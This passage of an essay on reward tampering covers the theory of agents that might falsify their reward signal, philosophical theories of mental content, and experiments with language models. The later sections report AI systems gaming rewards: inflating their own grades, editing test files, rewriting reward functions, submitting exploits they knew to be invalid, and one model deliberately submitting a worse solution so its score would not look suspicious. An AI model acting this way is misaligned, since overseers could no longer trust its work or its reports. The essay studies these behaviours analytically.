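Without any constraint, the agent judges each action by the beliefs it will have after it sees the reward. Suppose it loses the game with its sensor fixed to report 1. Only u₂ gives a loss the value 1, so by Bayes' rule

P(u₂ | loss, reward 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1.

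The agent foresees becoming certain that losing was the goal, so it values losing at 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both goals, so the agent loses on purpose. It has to actually lose, because the false reward works only if one of the agent's possible goals can explain it, and neither goal values a neutral position at 1. The agent ends up believing in the less likely goal because that goal is easier to satisfy.

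The constraint from the introduction allows only actions after which the agent's forecast of its reward matches its beliefs about utility. After a loss, its beliefs about utility imply a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. With the rigged sensor it forecasts a 1 with certainty, so it may not rig the sensor. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but it is worth

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

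and the neutral position is still worth 0. The agent no longer wants to lose.

The constraint works because, when the forecast matches, the agent expects its later beliefs about its goal to equal, on average, its present ones. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to open the fridge shouldn't tell you whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Rigging a sensor is like deciding to open the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

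A designer could get the same protection by having the agent always plan with its current beliefs about the goal. Everitt and Hutter reject this because the agent would then try to avoid learning, which would change its beliefs and therefore what it pursues later. Their constrained agent plans with its future beliefs, so it doesn't have this incentive to avoid learning.

They also write that the agent could swap −1 and 1 in its sensor without breaking the rule. By their definition, that is true only in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 and swapping has no effect. After a loss, a swapped sensor would report 1 with probability 2/3, but the agent's beliefs imply a probability of 1/3. The rule needs to forbid this swap because an unconstrained agent would value losing with a swapped sensor at 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, more than a neutral position.

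Everitt and Hutter tested the idea on a toy world of 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor settings: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most experimental settings, the rule left the constrained agent only honest states to choose from. Both agents could pick any state directly and knew exactly what each sensor setting did, so the experiment checks the algebra but doesn't show how a trained system would behave.

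### States that somebody knows to be honest

For the rule to work, the agent's two sets of beliefs must match whenever its sensor is honest. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states that are certainly honest, for example by running the agent in situations where it can't have tampered with its sensors, and then deriving its beliefs about utility from its reward forecasts in those states. If the agent forecasts −1 with probability 2/3 after a loss it knows to be honest, its probability for u₁ must be 2/3. A neutral position wouldn't help, because the reward there is the same under both goals. In the toy world, which had ten possible utility functions and seven reward levels, two well-chosen honest states were enough to recover all ten probabilities.

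This method works badly for the magic box because no number of honest states can distinguish the box hypothesis from the camera hypothesis. The honest states determine only the combined probability of the two, so the designer has to decide how to divide it between them.

The constraint may still help. Suppose the agent knows how its camera works, so it predicts a reward of 1 if it puts up the card. If it gives the box hypothesis any probability, its beliefs about utility don't make a reward of 1 certain. The prediction and the beliefs then disagree, so the constraint forbids putting up the card. An agent that doesn't yet know what the card will do has no such mismatch and may try it, so in this unusual case a better world model protects the goal. The protection ends if the agent becomes certain of the camera hypothesis, because its prediction and its beliefs then agree. Everitt and Hutter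 list ontology identification among the open problems.

### When any reward might be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how well any agent could do if some of its rewards are false. In its model, each state has a true reward and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the observed one. This covers bugs and sensor faults as well as deliberate wireheading. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reward.

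Everitt and colleagues first show that, if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, no agent can do much better than the worst one. Take a robot that observes a reward of 1 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The true rewards might be 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower, or the reverse. The robot observes the same rewards in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it spends 30 of its 100 steps in the shower and the rest in the kitchen, it earns 70 in one case and 30 in the other, and the two totals add up to 100 however it divides its time. Regret is the true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knew the truth. A robot that stays in one room risks a regret of 100, while one that splits its time evenly has a regret of 50 in either case, which is the best it can guarantee. They prove that, in general, no agent can get its worst-case regret below half of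 the maximum.

An agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible, even if only a few states are corrupt, good states are common, and the agent can move to any state and stay there. The same is true of an agent that maximises its estimate of the true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. With 100 risky states, two of them corrupt, the second agent's average regret in the worst case approaches 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. After exploring, it settles on whichever state seems best, given its prior. But it would have observed the same rewards if that state were really the worst and the state with the lowest observed reward were the best. So besides aiming for the true reward, the agent needs some evidence about which observed rewards are false.

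In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the reward it observes there is too high, no other observation can reveal the error. "Decoupled" feedback lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower, and at most one of the two places corrupts what the robot observes there. If the robot learns about each place only while it is there, it can't rule out that both are worth 0, or that both are worth 1. If it learns about both places from each of them, and the observations agree, it can be sure that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1, because any other answer would require both places to be corrupt.

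The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it gets a report on that state from at least one place known to be safe. Otherwise, it needs reports from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt, so that a majority vote is always right. If three places could be corrupt, seven reports from different places are enough. Everitt and colleagues think that stories could meet this condition, since people can tell them anywhere about anything. They think careful human evaluations given in the lab could meet it too. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the agent sees only what the person does in the agent's current situation, and may misperceive it there every time.

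Someone in the lab could tell the agent that a world with a card over the magic box's display is worth 0.8, which contradicts the camera hypothesis's value of 1. However, this answer also reaches the agent through a microphone or a cable, so the agent could conclude that its goal is to receive high numbers by any route. The theorem rules this out by assuming that reports from safe places are true. Cohen's agent isn't given that assumption and would have to learn it from its percepts. Majority voting also doesn't correct mistakes that all the evaluators share, such as being fooled by the same fake diamond.

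Where better feedback isn't available, the 2017 paper suggests having the agent pick at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of seeking the highest reward. This method is called quantilisation. If at most a fraction f of states are corrupt, and good states are as common as assumed above, the average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √f)². This is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, and 0.19 if one in a hundred is. The robot would have many high-reward states to pick from, so it would probably not choose the shower. Quantilisation lowers the risk without settling what the reward refers to.

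### Does training produce an agent that pursues reward?

The agents discussed so far were designed to maximise reward or to infer a goal from it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that common training methods don't produce such agents. These methods use reward to adjust a network so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward, and the network need not represent reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

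In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were mostly about trash. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would only train it to press the button more. A robot that wants trash in the can has a reason to avoid this, just as it has a reason to avoid any other change to its goal.

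Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If the only rewarded place is also the only red object, training equally favours reaching that place, reaching red things and getting reward. This is Turner's answer to the common reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Similarly, people mostly want things other than genetic fitness, even though evolution selected for it.

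Turner and Cohen therefore start from the same ambiguity but differ about what happens when the agent discovers it. Cohen's agent is unsure what its goal is, so it puts up the card and adopts whichever hypothesis survives. Turner's agent already wants trash in the can and regards the button as a threat to that goal.

Turner allows several exceptions. AIXI maximises reward by definition, and some people seem to value reward for its own sake. Some learning algorithms provably end up maximising reward, but the proofs require the agent to try everything, which would soon destroy a real agent. An agent that happens to press the button early in training may learn to keep pressing it, so Turner would keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects. The agents in the introduction that refilled their own satiation signal fit this exception because they had their button from the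 start. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a network directly from the rewards it earns and don't use a model of the world to plan.

Cohen's shortest reply, in the Hear This Idea interview, is to ask whether an agent that isn't trying to get reward could really get far more of it than any person. His more detailed reply is about an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't rely on habits that worked in the last game, so to do well it has to use something it observes, probably the score, as evidence about what it should do in the new one. Whatever that observation is, some physical process delivers it, and the agent could interfere with that process.

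Cohen thinks part of the dispute is about wording. Turner would say that a chess agent just wants to win, while Cohen would say that it is convinced that reward comes from winning. He prefers his wording because it shows that the agent needs an enormous bias towards the intended hypothesis, and that somebody has to check that it has one.

Cohen points out that natural selection is slow and acts only on real lives, so sperm banks haven't existed for long enough to change what people want. A training algorithm with a model of the world can improve an agent's behaviour in situations that have never happened, including ones where the usual stand-ins for reward stop working. This is a good reply for agents trained with such a model, but Turner's note doesn't cover them.

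Others have tried to work out how far each view extends. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a question on LessWrong, reports that the writer Gwern had argued that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do have reward as their target, and asks for proofs or experiments. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) points out that some agents stop learning when training ends, while others, like people, go on learning as they act. Putting these points together, the two sides seem to be describing different machines:

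| Kind of agent | Role of reward |
|---|---|
| AIXI, or any planner that picks the actions with the highest forecast reward | Reward is the goal, as Turner and Cohen agree |
| A network that learned by a model-free method and no longer learns | Reward shaped the network and then stopped, as Turner describes |
| An agent that is still working out what to do as it acts | Reward is evidence about the goal, as Cohen describes |

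Language models don't fit neatly into any of these rows. They are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward are already available for it to strengthen. Turner's essay mentioned that starting from a language model might matter but didn't analyse this. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely, partly for this reason, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

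Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence so far in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without representing it, so they test whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behavior. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke a promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

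This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what its grader wants, which is a problem for anyone who took Turner's essay to rule that out. Turner's own definition requires a model to give up its task for the reward. The result doesn't meet that definition, because the model that broke its promise also completed its task. The test also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect some other goal.

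Højmark and colleagues add that the approval such a model was tracking is undefined when no grader is present. The model would then be in much the same position as de Blanc's agent after its model of physics changed.

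## The frog and the fly: what makes an inner signal stand for a distant object

Philosophers often use a frog to illustrate the distality problem, from which Cohen borrowed the words "distal" and "proximal". The frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Light bounces off a fly and forms a pattern on the frog's retina, and signals from the retina put part of its brain into a particular state. Most people would say that this state is about the fly, or in philosophers' terms, that the fly is its content. The distality problem is to explain why the content is the fly rather than the light or the retinal pattern, which also cause the state.

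The chain has the same structure as the one from the diamond to the machine's memory, except that no designer meant the frog's brain state to stand for anything. Philosophers who work on this want to explain content through causes, history and other natural facts. They can't appeal to what somebody had in mind, because having something in mind is what they are trying to explain.

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever causes it. On this theory, a frog's state could be about the pattern on its retina, and mistakes are impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a small fox that makes Joan think there is a cat. If every cause counts, her thought means "a cat or a small fox", so she was right. Treating the frog's state as being about the retinal pattern has a similar effect. An air-gun pellet can make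 a frog snap by producing the usual retinal pattern, so a state about that pattern would be accurate.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the frog sees the object as a fly, as food or as a dark speck. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson treats this as a separate dispute, because all three describe the object in front of the frog rather than its retina.

### One object, many routes

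In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Fred Dretske discussed a creature simpler than a frog. Some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen carry tiny magnets, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down into oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can make them swim up to their deaths. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' job is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of local magnetic north. Dretske accepted that nothing settles which job the magnets have, because the bacteria detect oxygen-free water only by detecting magnetic north.

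The case that an inner signal stands for a distant object is stronger when an animal can detect the object in several ways. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either one produces the same brain state. The state isn't about the image on the retina, because it also occurs when the rat only hears the snake, and it isn't about the sound, because it also occurs when the rat only sees the snake. That seems to leave only the snake as what the state is about.

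A similar argument works within one sense. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, builds a theory on perceptual constancy, the ability to track a stable feature of an object while the signal from it varies. A toad's visual system responds the same way to a prey-sized object 1 cm high whether its image spans 2 degrees (about 29 cm away) or 32 degrees (under 2 cm away), so no single image size corresponds to the response.

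The standard objection is that the state could be about a list of stimuli (this image, or that image, or that sound). In a comment on *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, a blog post about Dretske, the philosopher Dan Ryder pointed out that the list matches the state better than the object does. When a false alarm fools the rat, a stimulus on the list is present but the snake isn't.

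Dretske anticipated this objection and answered it by appealing to learning. If the rat learns to recognise rattlesnakes by smell, the list of stimuli that trigger its inner state gets longer, but the state keeps the same function, and only the snake stays the same throughout. Ryder replied that learning often does change what a concept is about, as when a student stops confusing mass with weight. He also thought the longest list could serve as a fixed content.

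Garson defends Dretske on this point by arguing that evolution gave rats a mechanism that responds to whatever stimuli learning recruits, rather than to any particular list. Since content follows function, no particular list can be the content. This seems right about particular lists, but "one of the stimuli I have learned to react to" also describes the near end of the chain, and it stays true for the rat's whole life. The obvious way to exclude this description is to say that the rat recruits those stimuli *because* they go with snakes, but then the argument depends on what the state is for and no longer on how many routes lead to it.

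The appeal to learning also leaves out animals that don't learn. On Dretske's 1986 account, if a frog's fly detector is innate and fixed, its state has no definite content. Schulte avoids this by requiring constancy instead of learning, and he adds a rule that a perception represents whichever of its normal causes is least like a list. Garson finds the rule ad hoc, and Ryder notes that some concepts do cover a list, as "jade" covers two minerals.

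Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, adds a historical objection. Suppose an animal's ancestors had constancy but always lived in such uniform conditions that the same object always produced the same retinal pattern. They would never have used the ability, and there would be as much reason to say the state is about the pattern as about the object. Balthazar calls this a minor objection that Schulte could probably fix, but it limits the appeal to many routes. The same object must actually have produced different patterns at some point in the animal's history, even if the animal is capable of telling object and pattern apart.

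### What feeds a frog

Ruth Millikan starts with whatever uses the signal, rather than what produces it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash means danger, however the first beaver noticed it. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal, and the system that controls the tongue uses it. To find out what the signal is about, Millikan looks at past occasions when the tongue system helped the frog's ancestors survive, and asks what the signal had to correspond to for that to happen.

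The frog's inner signal stands for the fly, rather than for the fly's image on the retina, because the fly is food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument that neither retinal images nor reflected light feed a frog. One can check this by removing one link in the causal chain at a time. If a stray nerve discharge had set off the tongue just as a fly came within reach, the frog would have eaten without any image of the fly. If the image had appeared without a fly, the frog would have gone hungry.

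This excludes the retinal pattern even for a frog that never learns and has only one way of detecting flies. The usual complaint is that Millikan's theory puts the content too far away, in things the animal can't detect. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means "no snorf here". But the kimu would run towards a red flag planted among the snorf, and a present-day kimu might never have seen a snorf. Pietroski thinks they obviously want to see red.

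Millikan accepts the odd result. She argues that a state needn't represent what causes it. Being nutritious has no look of its own, so a tortoise could hardly recognise food otherwise. Critics have also asked why the frog's state doesn't mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby", since the frog needed that too. Millikan replies that for this the frog's eyes would have to pick up signs of infection and crows, and they don't. Whether or not these replies succeed, the objections are about which distant fact the state represents, not whether it represents something on the retina instead.

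### Means and ends

Karen Neander wanted the content to be something in the world, but closer to what the animal can detect. Toads have brain cells that respond when something small and elongated moves along its own length, as a worm does. Cardboard moving the same way triggers these cells, and food that looks or moves differently doesn't. On Neander's theory, a perception is about whatever natural selection shaped the visual system to respond to, and selection can only have worked on sensitivities that toads had. So the toad's perception is about a small elongated thing moving lengthwise.

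Neander admits that selection also favoured responding to certain patterns of light, since a toad can't see a worm otherwise. She therefore adds that when selection favoured responding to one thing as a means of responding to another, the signal represents the latter. Responding to the light was a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse, so the toad's signal represents the object.

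That condition excludes the retina, but Schulte objected that it can make the content too distant. Suppose an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that need potassium evolve to snap only at the red ones. The toads respond to potassium by responding to red, so by Neander's condition they see potassium, although she wanted vision to represent only visible features. Garson doesn't count this as a distality problem, because the potassium is in the insect and the dispute is about which of the insect's properties the toad sees. Another drawback is that the theory counts few cases as clear mistakes. It implies that a toad that snaps at moving cardboard has seen correctly. A clear error requires something like brain damage, after which a frog may try to catch an experimenter's hand.

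Millikan and Neander both rely on history to explain what a signal stands for, and Donald Davidson's Swampman example challenges this. Colliding particles form, by chance, a perfect replica of Davidson, who talks just like him and fools his friends. On Millikan's and Neander's theories, Swampman's brain states have no content, because he has no ancestors and so none of his parts was selected for anything. Many people find that absurd. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is wrong, as it would have been wrong in 1700 to think that something other than H₂O could be water. If they are right, nothing about a creature's present signals settles what they stand for, and the creature couldn't find out by examining them.

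### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor tried to explain what a brain state means without appealing to its history. On his theory, a state means "dog" if dogs cause it and everything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. A fox at dusk makes you think of a dog because you mistake it for one. If dogs no longer caused the thought, foxes wouldn't either, but if foxes stopped causing it, dogs still could. This one-way dependence explains why thinking "dog" when you see a fox is an error.

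The test gives the wrong answer when applied to the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out the argument for a simple case in which dogs cause an inner signal X by way of a single visual pattern. If dogs changed their appearance, they would stop causing X, but the old pattern would still cause it. If the pattern stopped causing X, dogs would stop causing it too. The dogs' ability to cause X therefore depends on the pattern's ability to cause it, but not the reverse, so the test implies that X is about the pattern rather than dogs.

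If many patterns and sounds can cause X, Fodor's theory does no better, because it then gives X no meaning at all. Dogs can still cause X when any one pattern stops working, and the look of a dog can cause X whether or not its bark does, so there is no one cause on which all the others depend. Fodor gave two reasons for thinking that his theory avoids proximal contents, but Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute his reasoning in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. Of the four theories, his seems the least able to exclude patterns on the retina from what a signal stands for.

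Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that newer theories based purely on information also put content at the wrong distance. Millikan and Neander conclude that the frog's signal stands for the fly by asking what the signal did for the animal. Theories based only on what the signal correlates with have trouble explaining why it stands for the fly rather than for what happens in the frog's eye.

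### Objects as possible sensations

All four philosophers assume that the fly is distinct from the sensations it causes. Phenomenalists deny this. John Stuart Mill, in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), described matter as a permanent possibility of sensation. A. J. Ayer turned the idea into a claim about language in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), arguing that we can translate statements about objects into statements about actual and possible sensations. "There is a desk in the next room" then means, roughly, that anyone who went in would have sensations of certain kinds. One attraction of this view is that the desk is no longer something beyond the sensations that give us evidence of it.

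For a phenomenalist, it is correct to identify objects with percepts, but a photograph of a diamond is still not a diamond. The diamond is a whole system of possible sensations, including what you would feel if you picked it up and what you would see if you walked round it, and a photograph provides only one or two of them. But if no possible experience, including that of leaving the simulation, would ever reveal the difference between a simulated diamond and a real one, then for a phenomenalist no further fact distinguishes them.

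In "The Problem of Empiricism" (1948), Roderick Chisholm argued against this translation. His immediate target was the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who, like Ayer, held that statements about objects entail statements about sensations, though their wider views differed. In one of Lewis's examples, if there is a doorknob in front of me, and I seem to see it and to reach out and grasp it, then in all probability I will feel it.

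Chisholm's argument relies on the logical rule that if a statement entails something, it still does after you add more information. A doorknob could be right in front of me while I am paralysed, only have the delusion of moving my hand, and never feel anything when I seem to grasp. I wouldn't feel the doorknob then, so its presence alone doesn't entail that I would. In general, what an object makes someone feel also depends on the observer and the conditions.

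If a phenomenalist adds "provided that I'm not paralysed and the conditions are normal", that clause also needs translating into sensations, because paralysis is a fact about a body, which is a physical object. Chisholm can then ask the same question about the new translation.

Lewis replied the same year, pointing to the words "in all probability". Probabilities don't obey Chisholm's rule. If all we know about an animal is that it's a bird, it probably flies. Learning that it's a penguin tells us that it doesn't, but this doesn't refute the first statement. Similarly, learning that I am paralysed changes how likely I am to feel the doorknob without showing that Lewis was wrong.

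This reply is good as far as it goes, but it doesn't explain where the probability comes from. Suppose everyone who isn't paralysed feels the knob. If one person in a hundred is paralysed and deluded in this way, the probability of feeling it is 99%. On a hospital ward where half the patients are, it is 50%. "Doorknob" means the same in both places, so the difference comes from facts about the observers, which is more or less what Chisholm had said.

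By the time he published *The Problem of Knowledge* (1956), Ayer had given up on translating statements about objects into statements about sensations. Michael Pelczar's *Phenomenalism* (2023) defends another form of phenomenalism, a view about what the physical world ultimately is, which doesn't require such translations. Chisholm's argument doesn't directly challenge that view, but it does count against the idea that "diamond" was always just shorthand for certain sensations.

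### Goals that are about experience

Some goals are about experience, regardless of which objects cause it. Someone with a toothache wants the pain to stop, and someone who puts on a favourite record mostly wants to hear the music and doesn't need an orchestra in the room. The kimu, as Pietroski describes them, also have this kind of goal, since a red flag satisfies them as well as a sunrise does. A person who pursues such a goal by arranging their own sensations is not mistaken about what they wanted.

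Nozick used the experience machine, which Everitt and Hutter compared to the delusion box, to ask whether people want anything besides experiences. In his description in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), you would float in a tank while electrodes in your brain gave you experiences you had chosen, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You would believe they were real. Nozick thought that most of us wouldn't plug in, because we want to do certain things, not just feel as though we had done them. He thought we also want to be a certain kind of person, which someone in a tank isn't, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

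Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were just attached to the life they already had. In "If you like it, does it matter if it's real?" (2010), he reversed the question and told students that they were already in the machine, by mistake, and could leave. 87% chose to stay when the life outside was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, and half when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. With no information about the life outside, 46% stayed.

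If people valued contact with reality above all else, nearly everyone should have left. But staying doesn't show that they care only about experience, either. Leaving would mean abandoning everyone they had ever loved, and a person might stay for their family without having absorbed that the family was simulated.

Dan Weijers (2014) asked students a question close to Nozick's original, and 84% refused to plug in. Many of them gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as the risk that the machine would break down. He then asked about a stranger who had already spent half of their life in a machine, which reduces the bias towards the familiar option, and a small majority chose the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that about 30% of people would accept the machine but about half would take a pill with similar effects, so some people seem to be objecting to the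 tanks and electrodes. A 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers found that 77% said they wouldn't enter the machine and 13% said they would.

The studies cast doubt on Nozick's "most of us" and suggest that people differ, though many still want to actually write the novel. All the participants already distinguished writing a novel from seeming to write one, so they could say which they preferred. Someone who had never had to distinguish the two would have to decide what they had wanted all along.

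## Language models that grade themselves: what experiments show

Researchers can create a simple version of this situation by letting a language model grade its own answers. The model writes an answer and then a grade, which its trainers intend as a measure of the answer's quality. If the grade also determines the model's reward, the model can get more reward without answering any better.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds, and each round made well-rewarded output more likely. "Grade inflation" is the model's average grade minus its average accuracy.

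| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | no | an outside measure of accuracy | not applicable |
| Honest | yes | an outside measure of accuracy | about 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade | about 0.92 |

When Llama's own grade served as its reward, the reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Inflation on film reviews was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic.

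The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use identical prompts, so the link to reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation on summaries. The other 0.55 appeared even in the Honest condition, where a high grade earned no reward. Some of that 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because ROUGE, the accuracy measure for summaries, counts overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low.

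As with the delusion box, the false signal always gives the maximum reward, which is 1. A short proof in the paper shows that each honest step loses at least 1 − r in reward on average, where r is the highest average reward that honest work can give. This minimum loss is 0.8 per step when r is 0.2, but only 0.05 when r is 0.95, as for sums the model nearly always gets right.

The proof doesn't explain why accuracy fell, since a model could write a good summary and still give it full marks. More likely, training adjusted the answer and the grade together, so a high grade reinforced whatever answer came before it. Mistral still got 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two rewards that add up. But a right answer earned no reward in this condition, so Mistral may just have kept an ability it already had.

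Separating the grade from the reward removed these models' immediate incentive to inflate their grades. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model could realise that people use its grades to decide whether to trust or deploy it, or what data to train on next, and could inflate them for that reason.

### Measures that start out accurate

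A model's own judgement can also be a good guide to the truth at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it. Early in training, the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. At its peak, it was about twice as accurate on unseen competition problems as at the start.

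On a large set of harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This maximizes the reward because all 32 answers to a problem then agree.

Taking the majority answers from a fixed copy of the original model kept training stable, with similar accuracy. The model being trained could then no longer change the answers that determined its reward. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that another approach, a fixed bonus for rare answers, can prevent collapse if it is added before a common training algorithm rescales the rewards, but not if it is added afterwards.

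A late switch from the object to the signal is weak evidence of redirection. This model got better at mathematics for hundreds of steps before it started pursuing the signal, which looks a lot like redirection from outside. But its reward had been agreement from the start, training kept changing the model throughout, and nobody taught it anything new about where its reward came from.

Agents that operate a computer show a similar gap when another model judges their work. In one set of runs in *SeekJudge* (2026), the pass rate rose over 75 training steps by 30.1 percentage points according to the judge, but by only 5.1 according to a rule-based check. With a better judge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. The agents had learned to produce work that the weaker judge wrongly accepted, which is reward hacking but not necessarily tampering.

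Besides the tomato-watering task, Çağatan and Zhao used a boat race in which stepping onto arrow tiles earns reward and a hidden score measures progress around the circuit. They trained models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and models of every size learned to step back and forth over one arrow. The two largest ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. A much larger model that completed laps without this training observed a reward of about 24. Since going back and forth earned nearly as much reward as racing, training favored laps only weakly, and the trained models settled on the first strategy that worked.

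Interest in language models that interfere with the reward itself goes back to a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to, in under 1% of held-out cases according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). Further training did not eliminate the behaviour, but the series of tasks was artificial and may not resemble ordinary training. In August 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which agents had mainly tried to learn how an evaluation scored them, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

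### Four explanations for the same behaviour

These systems all act on a signal. To show redirection, an experiment would also need evidence that the system valued the object first, and that a change in its world model led it to take the signal for what it valued. At least three other explanations can produce the same behaviour:

| Explanation | What is happening | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
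| Learned habit | Training strengthened an action that used to pay | The agent keeps doing it even when it knows that something else pays more |
| A goal that was always about the score | The agent takes whatever route gives the highest score | It never had any interest in objects that don't affect the score |
| Deliberate tampering | The agent falsifies the score to get something else, such as being deployed | It knows the score is false, and stops if nothing depends on the score |
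| Redirection | A new world model changed what the agent takes its goal to be | It pursued unrecorded objects before the change and prefers the signal afterwards |

(An agent with a goal about the score may also tamper deliberately. The table keeps the two apart by reserving "deliberate tampering" for agents that want the score only as a means.)

The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that refilled their own satiation signal fit the first row. They earned an average of about 0.7 per episode from the task and the signal combined, while the best solutions earned at least 1.46 on every layout checked. Depending on the settings, they pressed the refill button on between 6% and 27% of steps, compared with the 14% expected from random choice.

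A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), describes a search for an internal reward that would help agents learn in a setting without the button. With the selected reward, agents' success rate on the key-and-door task averaged 83% over training. When Metoyer added the button, the average fell to 14%. Metoyer trained new agents from scratch for each condition, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent that had already learned to open doors would do with a new button.

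Habit is a poor explanation for how some language models behave. Højmark and colleagues repeated their o3 test, in which they changed what the model believed about its grader, on a model that had learned to cheat at programming by editing the test files. They trained copies of this model on invented documents about which coding style the grader preferred. Switching the grader's supposed preference changed the model's choice of style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the original model. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain the difference. As with o3, the test can't show whether the grader's approval was an end in itself.

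Other models knowingly submit invalid work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, and evaluators judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that drew attention to validity lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. Agents that did so had presumably not concluded that the score was the point of the task.

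Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Giving up part of its score to avoid being caught fits deliberate tampering better than habit, though a model that valued only the score might do the same if it expected to lose everything when discovered.

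*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports the model statements that sound most like redirection. Exploit rates across 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%. In 72% of the episodes with an exploit, the model gave an explicit rationale, and Thaman suggests that models often frame exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model might do this because its goal had been redirected, because it was making excuses for a habit, or because it had misunderstood the task from the beginning. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how the model understood the task before it found the exploit.

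### A direct test of redirection

An experiment could control that history. Most language models already know about cameras and photographs, so the test would need an invented world and an agent that starts without any account of how its readings arise. One version, which follows the diamond machine, could run like this:

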